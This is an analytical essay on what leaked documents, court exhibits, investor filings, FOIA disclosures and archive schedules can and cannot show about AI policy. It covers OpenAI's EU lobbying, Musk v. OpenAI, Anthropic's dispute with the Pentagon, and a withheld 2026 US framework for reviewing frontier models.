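In *Who's Afraid of WikiLeaks?* (2015), the political scientist Gabriel Michael argues that none of the methodological, ethical or legal problems with using leaked documents in research is a serious obstacle. He uses leaked documents to add details to the history of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that governments negotiated in secret. He also uses leaked diplomatic cables to show that what the United States said in public about protecting traditional knowledge, such as indigenous uses of plants, differed from what it did in private.

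In a post for the politics site Good Authority, Michael points out that cables cover the early stages of trade talks and show why some talks failed. This is probably the best argument for leaks as evidence, because abandoned negotiations, such as the Basel Committee's over liquidity, seldom leave a published text, while an embassy reporting on failed talks has to tell Washington what went wrong.

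O'Loughlin (2016), in *The Perils of Self-Censorship in Academic Research in a Wikileaks World*, had used another part of the same leak, the US military's logs of violent events in Afghanistan. O'Loughlin and two colleagues had just finished a study based on a public database of the conflict, so they could compare the two sources, which matched well by province and over time. The match is good evidence that nobody had fabricated the logs, and it shows how a researcher can test a leak against a source the leaker did not control. It can't show that the logs are complete, because both sources could have missed the same kinds of event.

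O'Loughlin also objects to a double standard. The US military gave chosen academics similar data on Iraq, and senior officials often pass secrets to favoured reporters to promote a policy. Such a release is no better a sample than a leak, because an official chose both the documents and who would read them. Researchers who refuse unauthorised leaks but accept authorised ones may therefore have a record that favours the government.

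O'Loughlin blames self-censorship for the shortage of research on the leaks, though he admits this is speculation, because people who drop a project rarely announce it. By mid-2016 he knew of no scholar the government had punished for using the material. However, *International Studies Quarterly* had for a time refused to handle articles that might count as mishandling classified documents, so some of the caution came from editors.

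Considered only as a way to gather evidence, Darnton's advice to cite journalists and avoid their documents has a drawback. Reporters look for stories, but a researcher who wants to know how often something happened needs the dull documents as well as the striking ones. Journalists also rarely explain how they searched. Darnton also recommends that anyone who uses a leak study it as thoroughly as an archive, which is hard to fault and would have improved most of the articles in the survey.

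Leaks in AI policy are usually small, often a single draft. In 2026 Gizmodo printed a draft executive order, and the signed order kept the draft's licensing clause unchanged. A forger would have had trouble guessing that wording, so the match shows that the draft was genuine, but not whether it was the latest version or whether the person who supplied it wanted to embarrass the White House or help the companies.

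### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had privately asked for parts of the EU's AI Act to be weakened, based on documents Perrigo had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests.

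The main document is a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Drafts at the time placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI worried that its general-purpose models would automatically fall into that category. A draft article would have exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI argued that this exemption would reward companies for not looking for misuse, and proposed instead to exempt providers that regularly assess the risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

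That was one of four requests, and they fared differently.

| OpenAI's request | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers that check for misuse and act on it | Member governments kept the original condition in December 2022, but the adopted law replaced the scheme with separate duties for general-purpose models |
| Do not class a system as high-risk because its text could pass for human writing | Parliament left the clause out in June 2023, and it is not in the adopted law |
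| Let providers make safety updates without a new assessment | The adopted law has no general exemption for safety updates |
| Do not treat uses such as drafting job adverts or exam questions as high-risk | The adopted law exempts some systems that only do preparatory work |

The papers prove that OpenAI made these requests, and roughly when. They also include the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting at which three OpenAI employees raised the same worry about general-purpose systems. OpenAI did not dispute the white paper and said it wrote it at the request of EU policymakers. Because the recipient released the white paper and the sender acknowledged it, it is about as reliable as this kind of evidence gets.

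The white paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the headlines suggested. In it, OpenAI praised the EU for attempting the law, and someone can sincerely want licences for the most powerful systems while objecting to strict rules for a model that drafts job adverts. But the papers do show that the company's private requests were much more specific than its public position and would have reduced its own obligations.

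The documents do not show that the lobbying requests had any effect. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for". This was true of much of Parliament's text, which Perrigo called final although Parliament still had to negotiate it with the member governments. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the American government warned the EU in October 2022 that such duties would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

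ChatGPT's popularity then surprised EU legislators in 2023 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*), and Parliament wrote new duties for what it called foundation models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported this separate category, but many others could claim some credit for it. Suppose that the clause on humanlike text had an 80% chance of disappearing if OpenAI's paper influenced legislators and a 60% chance if it did not. Its disappearance would then be only weak evidence of influence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

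An official's internal email citing the white paper as a reason for changing a draft would be better evidence. EU institutions can refuse to release documents that reveal their internal deliberations, so researchers who use information requests to study lobbying are more likely to get a company's letter than the official's reaction to it.

Dates on released documents can also mislead. One copy of the white paper has a Commission registration number dated 11 May 2023, eight months after OpenAI sent it, perhaps because staff registered it only when handling a request for documents. A researcher who relied on that date might wrongly conclude that OpenAI wrote the paper in response to the excitement about ChatGPT.

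Results also depend on which institution receives the request. Some of the pages that national governments sent Vidal and Muftić were blacked out except for a few words. Vidal notes that contacts between companies and EU institutions are easier to find out about. OpenAI sent its paper to officials at both the Commission and the Council, but a company that lobbied only in national capitals might have left almost nothing for an outsider to find, even though national governments had to approve the law.

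Requesters also influence what comes out. OpenAI may look unusually active only because nobody asked about its competitors. American requesters who sue have an advantage because a judge can order the agency to list each document it is withholding (a Vaughn index). This may happen with the unpublished US framework.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, left its board in 2018, and sued it in 2024, alleging that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken their promises about its charitable mission. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, including emails and diaries that companies would not normally release. Most of this material stays confidential, but the public sees what lawyers attach to their filings or show in court, plus anything a party publishes to win over readers, as OpenAI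 did with some of Musk's emails a few days after he first sued.

The exhibits established that in 2017 Musk and the other founders privately negotiated over a for-profit company, and that the talks broke down largely over control. Musk wanted initial control of the company. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, objected in an email that September that Musk might end up with absolute power over a very advanced AI. Each side had its own copies of these messages, so neither could have altered or invented them without the other noticing. Musk and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the negotiation, but neither denies that it took place.

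Musk and OpenAI still dispute whether OpenAI's leaders were honest when they told Musk they were committed to the non-profit. Musk's lawyers quoted private notes in which Brockman worried, in late 2017, that such a commitment would be a lie if OpenAI changed its structure a few months later. OpenAI responded in January 2026 by publishing longer passages from the notes and accusing Musk of quoting selectively.

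Brockman's notes are unusually good evidence in one respect. He wrote them for himself, so, like Federal Reserve officials before 1993, he had no reason to perform for an audience. But he was thinking aloud over several weeks, and someone who is undecided will write sentences that support both sides. To limit selective quotation, US courts let one party respond to an excerpt by insisting on any further part of the document that fairness requires. This helps with the surrounding paragraph but less with the hundreds of other notes and emails that neither party used. A verdict may not settle the matter either, because a jury answers the legal questions that the judge gives it, and the result can depend on something as narrow as whether the plaintiff sued in time.

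### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were negotiating over military use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the freedom to use the models for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued in March.

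One exhibit is an email of 4 March from Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had led the talks, to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attached it to her sworn statement. Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" on both issues, after the administration had publicly broken with the company. The email is strong evidence that he did not regard the sides as far apart, because it comes from the government's own side and weakens its case. But a negotiator may say that a deal is close to encourage the other party to sign.

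Anthropic and the government still disagree about whether the company asked for a say over military operations. Government lawyers argued that it had sought a kind of veto. Heck swore that neither she nor anyone else at the company had ever requested such a role during the negotiations. Much of the bargaining took place in meetings and phone calls, and each side submitted statements from its own people. John Dean's testimony showed that even sincere witnesses can misremember who said what, and no recording has come out that could settle this dispute.

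Evidence is selected differently in this kind of lawsuit. A court reviewing a government decision normally looks at the file officials had when they made it, so the government compiles much of the evidence itself. The file still hurt the government's case, because it included an internal memo in which officials complained of Anthropic's "hostile" manner in the press. Federal judge Rita Lin cited the memo when she blocked the designation in late March, pending a full hearing. She thought it likely that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law.

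The memo is better evidence of motive than either side's public statements, because its author was explaining the decision to colleagues. But officials often give several reasons for a decision, so the memo's mention of the press does not rule out a real worry about relying on a supplier that restricts how the armed forces use its product.

Lawsuits also affect which company behaviour researchers notice. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs of industry influence over AI regulation and found 249. One of the two most common categories was "elusion of law", which covers alleged breaches and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Such breaches may be that common, but they also lead to court cases, which attract more news coverage than private meetings with regulators. Birhane and colleagues state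 that their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

### Filings for investors

Publicly traded companies must publish regular reports, and in the United States false statements in them can lead to penalties and lawsuits from investors. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle a complaint from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. For about two years, its filings had described the misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when the company already knew that a researcher had passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

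The threat of liability makes specific figures in filings more reliable than those in press releases. Filings can also reveal facts about a company that publishes no accounts of its own. In October 2025 Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI, reported that its share of OpenAI's losses had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. Reporters calculated from these figures that OpenAI must have lost more than $11 billion that quarter.

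Silence in a filing is much weaker evidence. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which leaves out most meetings with officials. They usually have to file major contracts, but may black out terms they treat as confidential and that are not important to investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A company that says nothing about a negotiation is therefore often safer than one that describes only part of it.

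The long lists of risks in these filings don't help much either. Lawyers include almost every danger they can think of, because a warning protects the company if things go wrong. A company that had just persuaded a ministry not to adopt a new rule might tell its investors only that future AI laws could raise its costs.

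## When will the records of AI policy open, and what will be missing?

Lawsuits and leaks reveal a few documents at a time, but governments also open whole files after a set number of years. The Federal Reserve's five-year wait is unusually short.

| Records | Usual delay | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| US classified records | 25 years, to 31 December of that year | Nine kinds of sensitive information, for up to 50 or 75 years and sometimes longer |
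| US *Foreign Relations* series | 30 years after the events | A selection only; editors may cut text if they mark the cut |
| US presidential records | 5 years after the president leaves office, or up to 12 for six categories | Classified information, company secrets and claims of privilege can last longer |
| UK government records | 20 years | Departments can keep files longer with a minister's approval; commercial interests can justify secrecy for 30 years |
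| EU institutions' records | 30 years | Privacy, commercial interests and classified documents |

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) automatically declassifies American records of permanent historical value after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them. But an agency head can exempt information whose release would, for example, weaken American cryptographic systems or seriously harm relations with a foreign government. For a block of related files, the 25 years are counted from the newest record, so if officials keep adding to a file on an AI agreement until 2034, a page from 2024 may stay closed until the end of 2059. Declassified pages can still be withheld for other reasons, such as protecting a company's trade secrets.

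Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document sooner, if they can describe it well enough for staff to find it. That is hard for an outsider who does not know what exists, and the agency may refuse to say whether it has such a document.

The *Foreign Relations* series is the State Department's published selection of documents on American diplomacy. U.S. law requires the department to publish them within 30 years of the events and forbids omitting facts of major importance to a decision. The department often misses the deadline. Its volume on the SALT negotiations came out in 2010, 38 years after Nixon signed the agreements. Immerman's *History, Strategy, and the Imperative of Declassification* describes a worse case, the 1989 volume on Iran, which did not mention the CIA's part in restoring the Shah in 1953. The outcry led Congress to pass the current law in 1991, but the corrected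 volume did not appear until 2017, and crucial documents are still secret.

Presidents can close six categories of their records, including confidential advice and company secrets, for up to 12 years (U.S. Code (2019)). Freedom-of-information law applies after that, except that the government can no longer withhold records as internal deliberations. It can still withhold trade secrets, so a memo advising the president on a company's proposal may open years before the proposal itself.

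### Which decisions open when

| Decision | Whose records | Earliest routine opening |
|---|---|---|
| Seven AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, July 2023 | Biden White House | January 2030, or January 2037 for confidential advice |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | UK government | End of 2043 |
| Deal on the AI Act, December 2023 | EU institutions | December 2053 |
| First US–China government talks on AI, May 2024 | *Foreign Relations* series | 2054, if on time |
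| US AI Safety Institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Unclassified agency files | No fixed date |
| Britain's refusal to sign the Paris text, February 2025 | UK government | End of 2045 |
| Executive order on advanced AI, June 2026 | Trump White House | January 2034, or January 2041 for confidential advice |
| Classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, under the same order | Several US agencies | End of 2051 |

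The Trump dates assume that he leaves office in January 2029. The last row follows from the White House order, which directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process.

Anyone can already request the unclassified files of an ordinary US agency, as journalists did with the Commission's papers on OpenAI. The agency can withhold internal deliberations until they are 25 years old, and trade secrets for longer.

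These archives will open too late to be much help to anyone writing AI policy this decade. The shortest wait in the table, for the 2023 voluntary commitments, is about six and a half years, whereas Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview less than three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The archives will also open late for researchers who want to interview the people involved. An official who was 50 during the last night of talks on the AI Act will be 80 when the EU's files open.

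### The dispute over presidential records

The opening dates for White House records depend on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which the Trump administration rejects. Presidents used to own their papers. When Nixon resigned, he arranged to take his tapes and more than 40 million pages to California, on terms that allowed the tapes to be destroyed eventually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). Congress overrode the arrangement, which is why historians could hear Nixon working on a cover story for Kissinger's arms talks. The 1978 act then made the official records of later presidents public property.

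In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* concluded that the Act exceeds Congress's powers. Historians and watchdog groups sued. On 20 May Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to comply with the Act, which also covers documents on personal devices (Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act*, 2026). He found a "substantial risk" that the White House was failing to preserve records or soon would be (Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*). CBS News reports that the order took effect on 26 May and does not cover Trump or Vance. Appeal judges questioned the government's lawyer sharply on 16 October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

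Sacks reportedly took the industry's complaints to Trump on the night of Bates's ruling, and Trump cancelled the signing the next day. Both events fell in the eight weeks when the government held that the president did not have to follow the Act and no court order was yet in force. Outsiders do not know whether anyone discarded any records. But if the files for those weeks are thin, a researcher could infer little from that, because careless record-keeping would have lost innocent papers too.

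If the government wins, Trump could treat his papers as private property, and the 2034 and 2041 dates would no longer apply. American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) describes a brief in which former security officials say that notes of talks with foreign leaders often exist only in presidential papers. American Oversight is one of the groups suing, but the point is plausible. Without such notes, the only record of what a U.S. president told China's president about AI could be in Beijing.

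### Records that nobody has to keep

Companies have no general duty to keep an archive, but some laws make them keep particular records, usually for a short time. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets large developers black out parts of the safety documents they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A company that deletes everything as soon as the law allows will have none of these records left in 2053, when the Commission's files open. Historians will then probably find the company's letters to officials but not the internal emails that show why it wrote them.

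Officials' messages may also be lost. In March 2025 the US national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a group chat on Signal, a messaging app, where senior officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. Some of the messages were set to disappear after one week and others after four. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, told Britain's Covid inquiry that he had lost his WhatsApp messages from the pandemic because he had changed phones several times.

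American rules require White House staff to copy work messages from private accounts to official ones. DRG News (2026) reports that Bates's order repeats this for texts and disappearing messages. But the rule works only if the person who chose the private account copies the messages. It also doesn't cover outsiders. If Sacks held no government post when he saw Trump, his own notes of the visit belong to him.

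Many international meetings on AI, unlike those of the Basel Committee, have no common secretariat to keep their records. The AI summits move from host to host, and the G7, which set up the Hiroshima process, has no permanent staff. Drafts of the texts they negotiate are scattered among the participating governments, each with its own rules for releasing records. One advantage is that the British may open a draft in 2043 that the EU will hold back until 2053. Unofficial dialogues, such as the Geneva meetings between AI companies and Chinese experts, leave records only with the people and organisations involved.

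### Two billion emails a year

Even good records need someone to review them. The historian Matthew Connelly reports that in 2013 the Department of Defense declassified less than 23% of the pages it reviewed under the 25-year rule. The CIA released barely 20%, not counting its clandestine branch. These rates are more than a decade old and concern mostly paper files, so they are a rough guide to 2051. In *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, David found a similar pattern in an earlier period. The declassification programme began in 1995 to release huge numbers of records quickly, but later orders pushed back the deadlines and added exemptions, and few high-level records came out.

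The fifth of the pages that is released is a biased sample. Connelly argues that officials systematically withhold evidence that would embarrass them. The executive order forbids classifying anything to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can't check whether agencies obey without reading the withheld pages.

Electronic records make reviewing a much bigger job. Connelly counts more than 40 million emails from the Clinton administration and two billion a year at the State Department. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each email and worked 1,600 hours a year would get through 192,000, so the State Department would need more than 10,000 reviewers to keep up.

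Agencies avoid this mainly by keeping less. Since 2013 the National Archives has let them preserve senior officials' email permanently and delete most other people's after seven years, or three for support staff. If only 1% of the State Department's email counted as permanent, about 100 reviewers could handle it. But the person who negotiates the technical terms with an AI company may be junior, and an agency using this system could delete their 2024 email in 2031. The senior official's mailbox may hold only a two-line summary of the negotiation.

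Connelly also warns that electronic files arrive in bulk, without the order in which officials kept them. Researchers then depend on keyword searches, which carry the risk of bias that Lee describes. Connelly thinks computers could also help, for instance by identifying the subjects most likely to stay classified.

### Sealed interviews and the Belfast tapes

A researcher can record an insider's account now and promise to keep it closed until, say, 2040. This lets the insider speak while the memory is fresh, without worrying about immediate press coverage, though a court could still order the account released early.

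Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, mostly republicans and loyalists who had fought on opposite sides. The interviewers promised nobody would hear the tapes until the speaker died. The college's contract with the project's director promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed, but the forms the interviewees signed did not mention that limit.

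In 2010 the project's director published a book based on interviews with two men who had since died, which drew attention to the rest. The next year the American government, on behalf of the British authorities, subpoenaed tapes that might be relevant to the 1972 murder of Jean McConville. The director and the main interviewer fought the subpoenas and lost. Boston College appealed, and in 2013 a court cut the material it had to hand over from 85 interviews to parts of 11. Police in Northern Ireland used the tapes to make arrests and bring charges. The college later offered to return recordings to anyone who asked, so historians lost much of the archive.

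The tapes were also poor evidence. In 2019 a judge in Belfast refused to admit them against Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, and the jury cleared him. The judge thought the promise of secrecy had left Bell as free to lie or exaggerate as to tell the truth, and criticised the interviewer as biased. Sealing an interview gives people fewer reasons to be guarded, but it also means nobody can contradict them soon.

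AI insiders are less likely to describe murders, but their employers are often in court. The risk of a subpoena also grows the longer the records stay sealed. If the chance of a successful subpoena is 2% a year, it is 18% over ten years and 40% over 25. Researchers can reduce the harm by stating the legal limits on the consent form and by not recording details they don't need.

### Deposits and litigation holds

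Officials and companies can also give their papers to an archive on agreed terms. *44 U.S.C. § 2111* lets the National Archives accept former officials' papers on such terms, as well as records from private sources that document what the government did. A company's notes of its meetings with a government testing body would seem to qualify. Few company lawyers would recommend donating them, though, because a well-organised archive is easy to subpoena.

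Donors also decide which records to include and who may see them. In 1976 Kissinger gave the transcripts of his official telephone calls to the Library of Congress and closed them to the public. Reporters sued, but in 1980 the Supreme Court held that freedom-of-information law did not require the State Department to recover them. The department obtained copies only in 2001.

The largest collection of company papers about a policy fight came out of lawsuits. Tobacco companies had to publish internal documents under settlements with American states in 1998, and the University of California, San Francisco, now keeps millions of them online. States suing an AI company could ask for a settlement that requires similar disclosure.

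A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant documents, a duty lawyers call a litigation hold. This can save material it would otherwise delete, but the duty covers only the subject of the case and ends with it. Companies also break the rule. A federal judge found in 2023 that Google had let employees decide whether to preserve their chats during antitrust litigation, while its system deleted many unsaved chats after 24 hours. Even when the documents survive, the court may order the other side to return or destroy its confidential copies after the case ends.

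### Writing the inference down now

Outsiders can write down what they think happened without anyone's cooperation, then check their accounts when the archives open. Connelly suggests that historians should predict what newly declassified documents will reveal and state their confidence, so that others can judge how they went wrong. George scored wartime analysts' inferences in a similar way, though the analysts had not written them to be scored.

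A useful entry has a date, a claim, a probability and a description of the document that would settle it. For the AI executive order, the claim might be that company lobbying shortened the review window, with a probability of 56%, and the document would be a staff draft from before Sacks's visit. The writer should deposit the entry with a library or journal, since people tend to remember their old opinions as more accurate than they were.

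One entry is almost no evidence of a researcher's accuracy. Suppose a researcher makes 20 claims, each at 70% confidence, and 14 turn out to be true. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 6% of the time. If the archives resolve only six of the claims and four are true, the figure rises to 34%. Researchers therefore need many claims, preferably including some that a lawsuit or a memoir could confirm or refute within a few years.

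Like George, researchers will be able to score only the claims that the archives cover, so each entry should include a second probability, the chance that the records will ever show whether the claim is true. That chance should be low for a conversation between Sacks and Trump that may have had no note-taker.

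## What can be inferred about a rule that outsiders may not read?

Records of the classified AI tests under the June 2026 executive order are not due for automatic declassification until the end of 2051. Outsiders know a little more about the rest of the scheme because a lawsuit has led the government to list some of the documents it refuses to release.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework, with its review window of up to 30 days. A classified benchmarking process sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers and officials would choose "trusted partners", organisations that get a covered model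 before the public does.

The government says that it finished the framework on time, but it has not published the text.

### From the order to the refusal

In September, Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued to obtain the framework. The table combines its *Complaint* (2026) with press reports and the government's list of withheld records.

| Date (2026) | Event | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
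| 2 June | Trump signs the order | Published text |
| 12 June | Export controls halt access to two Anthropic models | Court filings, press reports |
| 25 June | Earliest withheld message to an AI developer about trusted partners | List of withheld records |
| 26 June | OpenAI says it is limiting a release at the government's request | Company statement |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic | Anthropic's announcement |
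| 14 July | The White House launches GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Press release |
| 31 July | Date on the framework | List of withheld records |
| 3 August | An official says the framework is complete | Unnamed source |
| 4 August | Officials go through it with invited companies | Press reports |
| 7 August | Protect Democracy requests the text | The request itself |
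| 1 September | Protect Democracy sues four agencies | Court filings |
| 15 September | It narrows its request | Court filings |
| 17 September | Latest withheld message about trusted partners | List of withheld records |
| 30 October | The government withholds every record it found | Letter to Protect Democracy |

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive of 12 June. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for users worldwide. According to the complaint, nobody had used this power before to control access to an AI model. The office then let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or saying how it had chosen them. It dropped the controls on both models after 18 days.

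Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report that on a Wednesday in the same month, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would at first offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. On Thursday 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed this to a request from two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science policy. OpenAI confirmed the request on Friday. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), the company called the limited preview a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the framework.

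The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on 2 July that an announcement about the rules might come within a week. It came a month later and did not include them. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an unnamed official said only that the work was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

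### What unnamed sources said was in it

Reporters learned some of the framework's contents from people who had attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the government would store the models in high-security environments, restrict employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models (those not released for others to download and modify) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that nobody had clearly defined either term. Companies were to submit nearly finished versions of their models.

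Axios and Fortune both report that officials from several offices, rather than a single agency, would run the review. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both were reporting on the same few meetings and may have spoken to the same person.

The accounts differ on whether the text was final. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the companies as reviewing a "current draft" on 4 August, a day after the official had called the framework complete. Both descriptions could be right if officials met their deadline with a version they expected to revise.

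### The list of withheld records

In an American freedom-of-information lawsuit, the requester must argue about documents it has not seen. A Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, makes this possible by describing each withheld document and giving the legal ground for withholding it. Foster (2026), an army lawyer, links the index requirement to two aims of transparency, better conduct by officials and public trust in government.

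Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny is a small news site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* independently confirms the refusal, and Protect Democracy has posted the letter and index.

| Records | Pages | Date | Description | Exemptions claimed |
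|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 31 July | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 24 May | Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 5 |
| 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | Emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects from disclosure, and here the government cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications.

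Page counts are also informative. According to Axios, the framework was supposed to set out requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and the use of the models. Seven pages is very little room for all that, so the detail may be in separate agreements with each company. The short length also makes Fortune's report of undefined terms easier to believe.

### Partners before rules

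The government was naming trusted partners by 25 June, 36 days before the date on the framework, so officials did not use the finished text to choose those partners. They may have used a draft or the general terms of the order, or decided case by case.

The government's index, OpenAI's statement of 26 June and the report of 25 June from an unnamed source all point to the same week. The unnamed source may have been an OpenAI employee who had heard Altman the day before, so perhaps only two of the three are independent. The messages from that week could also concern Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for part of June. The one letter from the Commerce Department would fit that explanation, since Commerce had imposed the controls.

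The sources describe the government's role differently. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Axios called the partners government-approved. Bot Mutiny's summary of the index refers to partners "cleared" for access, which implies that somebody could have said no. But lawyers wrote the index in October to justify secrecy on national-security grounds, and had a reason to make the process sound official. For the same reason, the phrase "covered model" in a description of a June email doesn't show that anyone had formally designated a model by then.

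Twenty-eight messages over 84 days is an average of one every three days. Developers release major models every few weeks or months, so officials were probably approving partners in batches or one at a time, rather than once per model. The messages average less than two pages, which leaves little room for reasons. In explaining why it withheld them, the government said that the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, so developers apparently proposed customers and officials responded.

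On legal authority, the government cites only the draft order of 24 May. Trump signed the final order nine days later, so the draft can't show how the agencies later justified the framework or the clearinghouse. The description mentions a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, so somebody had considered the question before the signing. The draft would be little help in explaining why the review window shrank, because it was written after David Sacks's reported visit to Trump.

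### What the agencies did not have to look for

A missing record is evidence only if the search would have found it. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) originally asked for six categories of record, including any that identified the companies taking part in the framework or the clearinghouse. By 15 September it had cut these to four:

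- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both schemes

The index therefore contains no list of participating developers, whether or not one exists. It also contains no comments from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google on the draft framework, although Axios reports that all three companies sent some. The government certainly holds more than these 30 records. The 132 pages that Marcus found almost entirely redacted came from the White House science office alone, before the request was narrowed. Those pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

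Other gaps come from which agencies were sued. Protect Democracy sued the two White House offices, the Treasury and the export-control bureau, but not the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) describes the center as the office that reportedly carries out the evaluations. Test results would probably be there or at the National Security Agency.

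The lack of any document on GOLD EAGLE's terms is more interesting, because the narrowed request asked specifically for such documents. Suppose an outsider had thought there was a 70% chance that officials had given companies written terms, and a 60% chance that the search would find them if they existed. Finding none would lower the 70% to about 48%. The estimate should not fall further, because the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon helped launch the clearinghouse and nobody searched their files for this lawsuit.

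The last message is dated 17 September, two days after Protect Democracy and the government told the court what the agencies would look for. The messages probably stop there because the search ended, not because the approvals did.

The same caution applies to the draft order of 24 May. The agencies cited nothing later on legal authority, which is some evidence that they wrote no formal opinion after the signing. But the Office of Legal Counsel was not a defendant either, and a request for records "identifying" the authority may not cover a long memo that merely discusses it. A voluntary scheme might not need much authority anyway, since no law stops a government from asking a company to cooperate.

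### How an unclassified text became a national secret

According to the complaint, an official said on 3 August that even when materials are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld the framework as classified and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

The official may have spoken imprecisely, or somebody may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after someone has asked for it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. There may also be two versions, an unclassified one for companies and a classified one that refers to the secret benchmarks. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the June order makes only the benchmarking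 secret. If so, the government would normally have to black out the sensitive lines and release the rest, but it says it can't reasonably separate out any part of the seven pages.

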